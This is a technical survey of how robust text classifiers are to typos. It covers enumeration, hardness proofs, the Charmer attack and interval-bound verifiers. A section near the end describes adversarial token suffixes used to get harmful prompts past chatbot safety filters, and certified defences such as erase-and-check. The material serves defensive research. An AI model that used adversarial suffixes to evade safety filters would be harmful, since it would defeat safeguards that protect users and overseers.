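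The search would visit only the states that strings in the neighbourhood can reach, but it saves time only when different strings lead to the same state. If every string produces a slightly different list of numbers in the network, the search has to follow each one separately and is no faster than checking every string.

### One bad string can hide anywhere

Suppose a verifier can submit strings to a classifier and see its answers, but knows nothing else about the classifier. If the verifier is deterministic and never issues a false certificate, it must submit all M strings in the neighbourhood before it can certify anything.

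To prove this, let f be a classifier that labels every string in the neighbourhood "legitimate", and suppose the verifier certifies f without submitting some string z in the neighbourhood to f. Let g be a classifier that matches f on every string except z, which it labels "spam".

The verifier's first submission is the same for f and g, because the verifier has no information yet. That string is not z, so f and g give the same answer. The second submission can depend only on the first answer, so it is the same too, and the argument repeats for every later submission. The verifier therefore certifies g as well. This certificate is false, because z lies in the neighbourhood and g gives it a different answer.

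Seeing the scores as well as the answers doesn't help the verifier, because g can have the same scores as f on every string but z. Choosing each string based on earlier answers doesn't help either, because the proof already allows for that. But the bound applies only to certificates of robustness. If a classifier is not robust, a verifier may find a bad string on its first attempt.

Letting the verifier choose at random helps little. If it submits N of the M strings, there is some string z that it submits with probability at most N/M. If z is the only bad string, the verifier misses it with probability at least 1 − N/M. To keep the chance of a false certificate to 5%, it must submit 95% of the neighbourhood, which is about 23.6 billion strings for three edits.

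One might object that no real classifier behaves like g, but a neural network easily can. Suppose that the network reads all positions of a text at once, with blanks at the end to bring every string to length L = n + k. We add one unit that computes

$$\max\bigl(0,\; a(x') - (L-1)\bigr),$$

where a(x′) is the number of positions at which the input x′ agrees with z. The unit gives 1 for z and 0 for every other string. With a large enough weight on its output, it changes the answer on z and nowhere else.

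To use fewer runs than there are strings, a verifier therefore needs some information about how the classifier works. Randomized deletion provides this information by certifying a majority vote, whose results cannot differ much between neighbouring strings.

### What random tests can show

Random testing gives a weaker conclusion. Suppose that a fraction p of the neighbourhood gets the wrong answer and we test N strings, drawing each one uniformly from the whole neighbourhood. The probability that none of them fails is

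$$(1-p)^N \le e^{-pN}.$$

This falls to 5% when p = (ln 20)/N, or about 3/N. If all N tests pass, we can therefore be 95% confident that at most a fraction 3/N of the strings fail.

A million random tests without a failure limit the failing fraction to three in a million. Among 25 billion strings, that still allows about 74,000 failures, and an attacker needs only one. Pushing the limit below a single string would take about 74 billion random tests, three times as many as checking every string once.

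Uniform random tests also miss most of the most likely typos, those with only one or two edits, because nearly all strings within three edits of a text are exactly three edits away. Of a million strings drawn at random from this set, fewer than 600 will be within two edits of the text, and probably none within one. It makes sense to check all 5,300 strings within one edit and use random tests only for larger edit budgets.

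Making random edits doesn't sample strings uniformly, because strings that several edit scripts produce turn up too often. A Levenshtein automaton solves this problem by letting us weight each move by the number of strings it leads to. Khmelnitsky and colleagues, in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks*, compared the two approaches and found that a check took 32.5 seconds on average with automaton sampling and 24.0 with random edits.

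Their own method combines random testing with an exact search. It runs a recurrent network on selected strings and builds a small automaton that gives the same outputs. It then searches the automaton for a bad string and runs the network on that string to check whether it is a real failure. If it isn't, the method corrects the automaton and searches again. If the search finds no bad string, the method compares the automaton with the network on random strings and corrects the automaton again if their outputs differ.

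On networks trained to recognise two simple artificial languages, this took 15.7 seconds per check. Those checks used a form of Hamming distance, and two further experiments counted only insertions of one dummy letter, so no experiment covered all three kinds of edit. The final step is still a random test. At the settings used in these experiments, a pass means, with 99% confidence, that a random test string has less than a 1% chance of failing.

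A separate experiment shows that such a method can overlook real failures. Khmelnitsky and colleagues checked networks against 138 specifications, or rules about the strings a network should accept. Pure random testing found violations in 122 cases, and the combined method found them in 109. The combined method was more than four times as fast, but it missed violations in at least 13 cases where random testing had found them.

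### Reading the weights

A verifier with access to a network's weights would find the extra unit that detects z, but verification may still be hard. Most of the hardness results concern networks built from ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum and replace it with zero if it is negative.

The basic problem, called reachability, is to decide whether a network has an input within given linear limits that produces an output within given linear limits. To test robustness, we let the output limits describe a wrong answer. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. This means that solutions are easy to check, but an algorithm that always found them in polynomial time could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

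Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the proof. To show that solutions are easy to check, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an input and running the network on it. But an input made of real numbers might need too many digits to write down, and their proof didn't limit the number of digits.

Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLU units are active. Given a guess, the remaining calculations are linear, so linear programming can find an input for that pattern or prove that none exists. A network with 100 ReLU units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of active units, or about 10³⁰. But if the number of units has a fixed limit, an algorithm can try every pattern in polynomial time.

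The other half of the proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. For text, the construction is short. Write each choice as a string of n characters, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause, add a unit that computes

$$\max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3),$$

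where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the truth values of its three parts. The unit gives 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Let the network answer "yes" when these units add up to zero, and "no" otherwise.

If the network outputs "no" on a string and n substitutions are allowed, it is robust on this neighbourhood exactly when the formula has no solution. An exact verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves NP-completeness for the general question of whether at most k changes to a network's input features can alter its output.

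Some classifier structures make the worst attack much easier to find. If the score is a single weighted sum, the worst attack changes the k features that lower it most, and sorting the features by their effect finds them. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved a similar result for some neural text classifiers, under a simplifying assumption. An attack on these classifiers that always takes the most damaging next step achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible damage. A defender who runs this attack therefore knows that no other attack can do more than about 1.58 times as much damage.

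### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, use a step called attention to let each position in a text draw information from other positions. Research on verifying them has concentrated on whether a given transformer accepts at least one text, which is a simpler question than robustness.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that when texts can have any length, whether a transformer accepts at least one text is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm always gives the right answer. The proof uses tiles with rules about which ones may lie next to each other. Each character stands for a tile, and the text lists the tiles of a triangle row by row. Attention looks up each tile's neighbours, and the transformer accepts the text if every neighbouring pair fits. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether such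 an arrangement exists.

That proof relies on hard attention, which takes information only from the positions with the highest score. Practical transformers use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to softmax transformers with only two attention layers and no information about the order of the characters. Such a transformer can count how often each character occurs and test whether the counts solve a polynomial equation. It then accepts at least one text exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide this for all equations.

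Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, which makes the question decidable but very hard. For one type of hard attention, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that it is EXPSPACE-complete, so any general algorithm needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. The question is this hard because a small transformer can check the steps of an enormous counter, and the length of the shortest text it accepts can be doubly exponential in the transformer's size. For deterministic automata, the same question takes only polynomial time.

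None of these extreme results applies directly to typos, because strings in a neighbourhood have at most n + k characters. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* shows that when texts have at most n characters, the problem is NP-complete if its size grows with n itself. If its size grows only with the number of digits in n, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm altogether.

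Limits on the length of the input text don't help if a model can write out unlimited reasoning before answering. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that such transformers can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide in general whether the model will ever accept even a single given text. A cap on the number of reasoning steps removes this problem.

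### What hardness means for one trained model

An NP-completeness result applies to a whole class of networks. Unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, every exact verifier will be slow on some networks in that class, but a particular trained classifier may not be one of them, and may not have any weakness to find. The hard cases in the proofs are networks that encode logic puzzles, tilings or huge counters, and training on film reviews need not produce anything similar.

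Even simple networks can be hard to verify, though. Sälzer and Lange proved that reachability remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard when all the weights and biases are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value. To show that a class of networks is easy to verify, one has to rule out the structures that these hardness proofs rely on. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for transformers that cannot encode large counters. They note that verifiers for simpler networks have made substantial progress over the past decade, while transformers remain largely out of reach.

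The results also leave room for incomplete verifiers, since none of these proofs limits how many texts a fast one can certify in practice.

For typos, it matters most that the edit budget is usually small and fixed, whereas the 3SAT construction lets the adversary change every character. With k fixed at 3, the neighbourhood grows only as the cube of the text's length, so checking every string takes polynomial time for any network that can classify one text in polynomial time. In complexity theory this counts as an easy problem, even though a 100-character text requires 25 billion runs of the network.

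## Experiments that check every string

Exhaustive checks of trained classifiers that allow all three kinds of edit have finished for one edit but not for two. Researchers have checked more edits only by restricting the kind allowed, for example to neighbouring keys or to deletions.

### One edit of any kind

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the exhaustive check on their small convolutional networks to compare it with a faster method of their own. Besides AG-News and SST-2, they used IMDB, a set of full-length film reviews, and Fake-News, a set of news articles. On each dataset they trained three versions of the classifier, which differ in how they measure the size of a vector, and repeated the training of each version from three different random starting points. The alphabet was every character in the dataset after lowercasing. They ran everything on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics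 processor (GPU).

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to list the strings within one edit of a text. The method puts a blank before, between and after the text's n letters, giving 2n + 1 positions, so "cat" becomes "_c_a_t_", with 7 positions. It then replaces one position at a time with each character of the alphabet or with a blank, and removes all the blanks from the result. Filling a blank inserts a character, and replacing a letter with a blank deletes it. Repeating the procedure on every string in the list gives the strings within two edits.

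The largest one-edit neighbourhood had 33,742 strings on SST-2 and 85,686 on AG-News. The longest SST-2 test sentence has 244 characters, so the counting formula implies an alphabet of about 70. The table gives the accuracy of the most robust version on each dataset and the range of average running times across all three versions.

| Dataset | Accuracy on unaltered text | Robust accuracy, k = 1 | Seconds per text |
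|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 69.95% | 48.78% | 2.3–4.2 |
| AG-News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 15–29 |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 130–262 |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 972–1,224 |

The robust accuracies are exact for the texts tested. Each dataset had up to 1,000 of these, except Fake-News, which had only 50. Those 50 articles took about five and a half days of computing across the nine classifiers, and the IMDB reviews took about 18 days.

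These classifiers were already a good deal less accurate than ordinarily trained ones, because their training limited how much one edit could change a score. With ordinary training, the same kind of network reached 86% to 89% accuracy on held-out SST-2 sentences. The robust accuracy on SST-2 is even lower than the accuracy of always choosing the more common of the two classes.

### Two edits: days for one news item

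For k = 2, Abad Rocamora and colleagues list every exhaustive run as out of time. Allowing two edits instead of one multiplies the number of strings by about half the size of the one-edit neighbourhood. If the classifier processes strings at the same speed, the running time grows by the same factor.

The 85,686 strings on AG-News are a maximum, though, while the running times are averages. AG-News texts have up to 844 characters but average about 240, and the number of strings within one edit is nearly proportional to length. An average text therefore has roughly 24,000 strings within one edit, and allowing a second edit multiplies the time by about half that number, or 12,000. For SST-2, where texts average about 106 characters, the same calculation gives 14,700 strings and a factor of about 7,400. Allowing a third edit multiplies the time again, by a third of the number of strings within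 one edit.

| Dataset | One edit, measured | Two edits, estimated | Three edits, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.3–4.2 seconds | 5–9 hours | 3–5 years |
| AG-News | 15–29 seconds | 2–4 days | 50–90 years |

These times are for one text on one GPU, and they assume that the program runs the classifier only once on each different string. A program that didn't recognise duplicates would take about twice as long for two edits, because it would make most pairs of edits in both orders. The estimates also assume that the program checks every string. A certificate always requires this, but the program could stop at the first wrong answer, so a text that is not robust may take much less time.

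Checking every string within two edits of 1,000 AG-News texts would take one GPU between six and eleven years. A thousand GPUs could do it in two to four days, so for a network this small, the main obstacle is money. Checking three edits would take the same thousand GPUs decades.

As the text gets longer, the time to check every string grows faster than the number of strings, because longer strings also take longer to classify. Doubling the length makes the check take about four times as long for one edit and eight times as long for two.

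### Restricting the typos

In their 2019 experiments, Huang and colleagues allowed each letter to be replaced by only one neighbouring key, so the q − 1 in the substitution formula becomes 1. The example "you've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, so up to three typos produce 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 altered versions, the number Huang and colleagues report.

The largest neighbourhoods in their test sets were:

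| Dataset | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| AG-News | 722 | 260,282 | not feasible |

The numbers match the formula for texts with 205 and 721 replaceable letters. On both datasets, the exhaustive check stopped before allowing one more typo, which would have required checking 73 million strings for the longest film review and 62 million for the longest news item.

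At one edit, the largest neighbourhood for film reviews is about 160 times smaller than the 33,742 strings possible when all edits are allowed. At three edits, it is millions of times smaller than the corresponding full set. But the result does not cover missing letters, extra letters or slips to any other key.

*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) covers a wider range of typos. It combines neighbouring-key substitutions with deletions, swaps of adjacent characters, or insertions of a neighbouring key. On film reviews, the exhaustive check allowed one substitution and one typo of the other kind, anywhere in the text. On AG-News, it allowed two of each, but only in the first 30 or 35 characters.

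That limit on position kept the check feasible. Four deletions and one substitution anywhere in a 300-character text can produce 20,252,321,116 strings. Four deletions and two substitutions confined to the first 30 characters produce only 7,499,469. Typos in the opening characters still cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained AG-News classifier from 87.5% to about 60%.

### What enumeration adds to a good attack

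An exhaustive check also shows how much an attack misses. HotFlip, which missed many typos in the 2019 experiments, uses the network's gradients to estimate which edits will do the most damage, instead of running the network on each candidate. It also did badly in the 2020 experiments, where an ordinarily trained film-review classifier had 50.7% accuracy under HotFlip and 25.8% under the exhaustive check, with one deletion and one substitution allowed.

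Charmer, an attack introduced by Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, runs the classifier many more times. It tries a space at each of the 2n + 1 positions (or a blank, where there is already a space) and keeps the 20 where this does the most damage. It then tries every character at those 20 positions and makes the most damaging edit. If the classifier's answer hasn't changed, Charmer repeats the process on the edited text until it has used up its budget. For an average SST-2 sentence, one round takes about 1,600 runs, compared with 14,700 for the full neighbourhood.

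Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared Charmer with checking every string at k = 1, for three versions of the classifier on four datasets. The classifier's accuracy under Charmer was never more than 0.17 percentage points above its exact robust accuracy, and the two were equal in five of the twelve comparisons. On Fake-News, Charmer was about 15 times as fast as checking every string.

The largest gap was on IMDB, where robust accuracy was 61.17% under Charmer and 61.00% under the exhaustive check. Over three classifiers and 1,000 reviews each, this means 1,835 cases survived Charmer, and the exhaustive check found a damaging edit in five of them. Enumeration therefore adds almost nothing to a measurement of such a network's robust accuracy at one edit. It is useful for certifying a particular text, because Charmer's output doesn't distinguish those five cases from the other 1,830. It makes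 sense to run the attack first and enumerate only the neighbourhoods of texts that survive.

We can't assume that Charmer is equally reliable at k = 2. It chooses its first edit before looking for a second, so it can miss a pair of edits that have little effect separately but change the classifier's answer together. Nobody has exact results at k = 2 to compare it with, so the wide range for AG-News at two edits could come from a weak certificate, missed attacks or both.

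Standard language models may leave few texts to certify. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues used an attack called Charmer on BERT, a widely used transformer, which had 92.43% accuracy on SST-2. One edit changed 64% of its correct answers, so its robust accuracy at k = 1 is at most 33%. With up to ten edits, Charmer changed all the correct answers, using 1.47 edits on average. On AG-News it succeeded in 98.5% of cases, with an average of 3.68 edits. In an example from a 2025 talk by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, inserting a backslash in the word "tweet" changed BERT's label for a sentence about Tesla's share price from business to science and technology.

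Training a classifier on attacks can increase the number of texts on which it can be proved robust. When the same researchers trained BERT on Charmer's one-edit attacks, the share of correct answers that one edit could change fell to 20%, but accuracy on unaltered text also fell, to 87.2%.

### Longer texts were more often robust

In the exhaustive checks by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, robust texts were longer on average than the others, even though a longer text gives an adversary more strings to choose from. On AG-News, the texts that were robust at k = 1 averaged 248 characters and the others 221. On SST-2 the averages were 110 and 93.

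Their explanation is that one character is likely to change the meaning of a long text less than that of a short one. The network's design suggests a more mechanical reason. The network adds up contributions from all positions, and one edit affects only the few groups of five or ten characters that contain it. A long review with many phrases that point to the right class can therefore have a large margin, while a typo has the same effect as in a short review.

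Part of the difference may come from the classifier's errors on unedited texts. A text counts as robust only if the classifier gets the original right, and the shorter group includes texts that it got wrong. If short texts are harder to classify, that alone would lower their average robustness.

The size of a text's neighbourhood is a poor predictor of how vulnerable the text is, and mainly determines how much computation it takes to find out. Long texts take the most computation to check, and because they are more often robust, the check more often has to go through every string.

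### Erasing tokens from prompts

Chatbots often have a safety filter, a classifier that labels each prompt as harmful or safe. Attackers can get harmful prompts past it by adding meaningless tokens. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, an exhaustive defence against this.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to append 20 tokens to a prompt, far too many to enumerate. But the defender only has to undo the addition, and the number of ways to delete tokens doesn't depend on the vocabulary. Erase-and-check therefore deletes up to k tokens from the prompt it receives, in every way the attack model requires, and runs the filter on each result. If the filter labels any version harmful, the defence rejects the prompt.

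Suppose that the filter recognises a harmful prompt in its original form, and an attacker adds at most k tokens. One of the shortened versions is then exactly the original, so the defence must reject the altered prompt. The number of versions depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a received prompt of n tokens, it grows as follows:

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Versions to check |
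|---|---|
| At the end | k |
| In one block anywhere | about nk |
| Scattered anywhere | up to order nᵏ |

The certified accuracy on harmful prompts equals the filter's accuracy on the unaltered ones, whatever the value of k. It was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter. With DistilBERT, a smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 test prompts.

The certificate doesn't cover safe prompts, and each additional version the filter checks is another chance for a false alarm. To reduce this risk, the researchers included shortened safe prompts in DistilBERT's training data. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the defence accepted 97% of safe prompts when the filter was Llama 2 and 98% when it was DistilBERT.

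Scattered additions take the most computation to defend against. With DistilBERT, checking a safe prompt took 0.01 seconds with no erasures, 0.32 with up to two, 4.59 with up to four and 28.11 with up to six. This growth is about what one would expect for prompts of only 15 tokens. A prompt of that length has 9,949 versions with up to six tokens erased, while a prompt of 100 tokens has 1.27 billion.

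Erase-and-check reaches six edits because the attacker can only add tokens. If the attacker could also replace or delete tokens of the original, the defender would have to guess the original tokens, and the number of strings to check would again depend on the size of the vocabulary.

Kumar and colleagues also tested versions that need less computation but provide no certificate. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and detected more than 90% of the attacks in 0.03 seconds per prompt. Another repeatedly deletes the token whose removal makes the prompt look most harmful, and it detected more than 94% of the attacks after nine deletions. Both results are for added endings of up to 20 tokens from one attack program, so a different attack might evade detection more often.

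Later defences have mostly replaced enumeration with random sampling. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) base a certificate for Llama-3 on copies of the prompt with random parts removed. In their tests, the defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) criticise erase-and-check for refusing too many harmless prompts in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. Their method randomly alters copies of the prompt, repairs them (for example, by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing), and takes a majority vote on whether to answer. The guarantee holds only if a single altered copy of the harmful prompt is sufficiently likely to be refused, which is a weaker basis than checking every version.

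An earlier method of this type, SmoothLLM, assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this is rarely true, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change, and proposed a probabilistic assumption instead.

For filters in everyday use, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) relies on trained classifiers and on people who try to break them. One of its designs had 2.2 times fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt than an earlier design. This result measures how well the design withstood those testers, but it does not bound what other attackers could do.

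## Interval bounds, and why insertions and deletions defeat them

Interval bound propagation avoids running the classifier on every string by enclosing all the strings in a box, which gives a lower and an upper limit for every number the network receives. It then uses the limits on each layer's inputs to compute limits on its outputs, up to the final scores. This works well for substitutions, at least in small networks trained for it. Insertions and deletions shift the text, which a box can't represent well.

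### The rules, step by step

Suppose that the inputs of a layer lie between the limits l and u, two lists with one entry per input. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights W and adds constants b. An output is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit. If W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, the new limits are

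$$l' = W^{+}l + W^{-}u + b, \qquad u' = W^{+}u + W^{-}l + b.$$

A ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both limits gives valid new limits. Applying these rules layer by layer produces limits for the score of each class. If the lower limit for the right class is above the upper limit for every other class, the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box.

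Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 1 and 2. The right class has the score ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the only other class has the score ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 2 and 4.
2. In the difference x₁ − x₂, the second input has a negative weight. The lower limit is therefore 1 − 2 = −1, and the upper limit is 2 − 1 = 1.
3. ReLU leaves the first pair of limits alone and turns the second into 0 and 1.
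4. The margin is at least 2 − 1 = 1. This is positive, so the method certifies the box.

If x₁ can go up to 4, the lower limit of the right score is still 2, but the upper limit of the other score rises to 3. The method now computes a lower limit of −1 for the margin and can't certify the box. The true smallest margin is 2 in both cases. The margin could reach −1 only if x₁ were 1 in one score and 4 in the other, which the method allows because the intervals don't record that both scores depend on the same x₁. Huang and colleagues expected this looseness to grow with the number of layers.

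### A box around a text

The networks of Abad Rocamora and colleagues embed each character as 150 numbers, so a box around a text of n characters needs limits on 150n numbers.

Suppose an adversary can substitute one character at any position. Every character of the alphabet then appears at every position in at least one allowed string, so the limits at each position must span the embeddings of the whole alphabet. The box therefore contains every string of the same length as the text. For a 100-character text over 27 characters, the adversary has 2,601 strings to choose from, but the box contains about 10¹⁴³. A certificate would require the classifier to give the same answer to all of them.

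One solution is to restrict what each position can hold. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) applies interval bounds to classifiers that read words, and lets each word be replaced only by a word from a short list. The box covers every combination of listed words, however many change at once.

In one experiment from the same work, interval bounds succeeded even though the box was almost unrestricted. An LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over long stretches of text, learned to tell whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same. The adversary could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary, yet interval bounds certified all 1,000 test sequences, because the right answer does not depend on the middle words. However, the sequences had at most ten words, and a classifier of film reviews can rarely ignore the middle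 of a review.

### Scaling up from one substitution

In 2019, Huang and colleagues found a way to take the edit budget into account. They start with the embedded text x and all the variants p₁, p₂, … that differ from it by one substitution. For a budget of k, they move each variant k times as far from the original, in the same direction:

$$z_m = x + k\,(p_m - x).$$

They then enclose x and all the moved variants in the smallest region without dents or holes, which consists of all weighted averages of these points. This region contains every text within k substitutions of x. For example, "cut" and "car" are each one substitution away from "cat". The substitutions affect different positions, so adding both differences to "cat" gives "cur". With k = 2, "cur" is halfway between the moved variants of "cut" and "car", so the region contains it.

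A linear function on such a region takes its smallest and largest values at the corners, so it is enough to pass each corner through the network's first linear layer and ReLU units and record the lowest and highest result for each unit. The ordinary interval rules apply to the later layers.

Suppose a unit counts the letters other than "a", and the text is 100 a's. A separate box at each position gives limits of 0 and 100 for any budget k, while the scaled region gives the exact limits, 0 and k.

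The amount of computation hardly depends on k. The method runs the first layer once for each variant with a single substitution (at most 205 per film review), then makes two passes through the rest of the network, one for the lower limits and one for the upper.

Interval bounds are very loose for ordinarily trained networks, so Huang and colleagues also trained networks to have tight bounds. Their training penalised both the error on the unaltered text and the error when the right class has its lowest possible score and the others have their highest. The weight on the second error rose from zero to 75% of the total during training.

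The table compares this with other kinds of training, for typos that replace a letter with a neighbouring key. Robust accuracy is measured with the exhaustive check.

| Training | Film reviews, accuracy | Robust at k = 3 | AG-News, accuracy | Robust at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 10.3% | 89.5% | 65.1% |
| With random typos | 79.8% | 13.7% | 88.4% | 72.0% |
| With HotFlip attacks | 79.0% | 25.8% | 90.5% | 81.6% |
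| With interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 87.6% | 87.1% |

Training with interval bounds lowered accuracy on film reviews by 5.6 points and made nearly all the remaining correct answers robust. But the networks were shallow, and each letter had only one permitted replacement.

The share of robust texts that the bounds can certify depends on the edits allowed. For typos in film reviews, Huang and colleagues found that the bounds certified about as many texts as the exhaustive check. The bounds did much worse for up to three synonym substitutions. In *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) report a verified accuracy of 44.5% for the 2019 method, compared with a robust accuracy of 76.5%.

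The region is large partly because words with similar meanings can have very different embeddings. When Huang and colleagues switched to embeddings that place synonyms close together, the bounds certified more texts, even for networks trained in the ordinary way.

*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* extended the interval approach to other changes that keep the length of a text, such as swapping two adjacent characters. For insertions and deletions, its training relies on a search for damaging examples, which can make a network more robust but does not prove that the network is robust.

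### What one insertion does

Putting an "f" in front of "lower" gives "flower", so the edit distance is 1. A comparison position by position looks very different:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | l | o | w | e | r | blank |
| **After** | f | l | o | w | e | r |

All six positions have changed. In a 100-character text, an insertion at the front can change 101 positions. We would need a budget of 101 to cover it with the scaled region for substitutions, and the region would then contain every string of that length.

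The table includes a blank because the two words have different lengths. With 150 numbers per character, "lower" becomes a list of 750 numbers and "flower" a list of 900, and no box can contain lists of both lengths. Adding blanks to the end of the shorter word makes the lists the same length, but the letters still shift.

*Text-CRS* (2023), whose certificates are statistical, avoids the shift by treating a deleted word as if it were replaced by a blank. Closing the gap then counts as a separate change, a reordering of the words, with its own limit.

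Transformers pose a further difficulty because they usually combine each token's embedding with information about its position. An insertion shifts every later token's position, so the network receives different numbers for those tokens even if the tokens themselves are unchanged.

Tokenizers can also turn a substitution into a change of length, since a misspelt word may split into more tokens than the correct one. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* compares tokenizers and reports that character noise at a level of 0.1 caused token edits equal to 66% to 86% of the original token sequence's length.

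### Why two insertions do not add up

Scaling up from one substitution works because the effects of two substitutions can be added together. Abad Rocamora and colleagues state without proof that this fails for insertions and deletions. We can see why by following "cat" through the procedure.

Padded with two blanks, "cat" occupies three of five positions. One insertion can fill the fourth position but not the fifth, so the fifth is blank in the original and in every variant. It stays blank when we double each variant's distance from the original. But two insertions can turn "cat" into "chart", which fills all five positions. Doubling the distances therefore gives a region that does not contain "chart", and a certificate based on this region would not cover it.

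We could instead wait until the network has pooled its results by adding them up over all positions. In a convolutional network, a group of letters contributes the same amount wherever it stands, so the shift no longer matters after pooling. But by then the results have passed through ReLU units, so the combined effect of two edits may no longer equal the sum of their separate effects.

Suppose a unit detects the letter pair "no". It adds 1 if a letter is "n" and 1 if the next letter is "o", subtracts 1, and applies ReLU, so it gives 1 for "no" and 0 for any other pair. The text "a great act" contains neither letter, so no single edit can produce "no". The pooled total is therefore 0 for the original and for every one-edit variant, and scaling up leaves it at 0. But two insertions can produce "a great noact", where the total is 1.

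Two substitutions can also produce "no", but the 2019 method handles them correctly because it scales before applying ReLU. At that point, the unit's value is −1 for a pair with neither letter and 0 for a pair with one of them in the right place. One substitution can therefore raise the value by 1, and doubling that change gives +1, so the bounds cover "no". After ReLU, both values are 0, so doubling the difference between them still gives 0. For insertions, scaling before ReLU fails because an insertion shifts the letters after it, and scaling after pooling fails because ReLU has already removed the difference.

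### The adapted method at one edit

Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted the 2019 method to all three kinds of edit by drawing the box after pooling. For each text, they ran the network up to the pooling step on every string within one edit. They then took the lowest and highest value of each of the 100 pooled numbers and used interval bounds for the remaining layer.

Without a valid way to scale up, the method works only for k = 1. Using it for two edits would require running most of the network on every string within two edits, which interval bounds are supposed to avoid.

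The method saves no time, even at k = 1. Only one small layer of the tested networks comes after pooling, so nearly all the work is in the part that the method repeats for every string. It took 1% to 29% longer than the exhaustive check in all twelve comparisons, which covered four datasets and three versions of the classifier.

It also certified fewer texts. The table gives the range over the three versions.

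| Dataset | Verified accuracy, k = 1 | Shortfall from exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 18.9–29.1% | 20–36 points |
| SST-2 | 16.1–33.9% | 6–33 points |
| IMDB | 37.6–61.5% | 6–14 points |
| Fake-News | 85.3–91.3% | about 1 point |

On AG-News, the exact figures were 48% to 62%, so the method missed at least two in five of the robust texts. The cause is the same as in the two-number example. Each pooled number may reach its lowest value under a different edit, but the box also contains the point where both are at their lowest, which no single edit can reach.

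The shortfall was smallest on Fake-News, whose long texts may have margins large enough for even a loose bound to certify.

These networks had not been trained with interval bounds. Such training made a large difference in the 2019 experiments, so it could raise the verified accuracy here too. Abad Rocamora and colleagues considered it impractical, because each training text can have tens of thousands of variants at k = 1. Even with better training, the method would still be slower than checking every string and be limited to one edit.

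### Recurrent networks: sharing work between strings

The shift is a problem only for methods that compare texts position by position. A recurrent network carries only its state, a list of numbers, from one symbol to the next. Whether it has read "lo" or "flo", the rest of the word is "wer". A verifier can therefore group partial strings by how much of the original they account for, regardless of their own length.

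Zhang and colleagues built a verifier called ARC on this idea. For each position in the original text and each number of edits used so far, it stores one box containing every state the network could be in. These boxes form a grid like that of a Levenshtein automaton, but merging all the network states at a grid point into one box keeps their number from growing too large to search, as it does in an exact search.

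If an adversary deletes either "to" or "the" from the text "to the movie", the network has read only "the" or only "to" before it reaches "movie". ARC computes the network's state in each case and encloses both states in a box. It then passes the box through the network together with "movie", the next word in both cases.

Merging makes the bounds less precise. If a number in the state lies between 1 and 2 for one group of strings and between 10 and 12 for another, the merged interval runs from 1 to 12 and includes values that no string in either group produces.

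The number of network steps grows only linearly with the length of the text. To cover all three kinds of character edit, one could combine the boxes from neighbouring grid points for a match, a substitution, an insertion and a deletion. For 100 characters and three edits, this would take about 1,000 interval steps, while enumeration would have to cover 25 billion strings.

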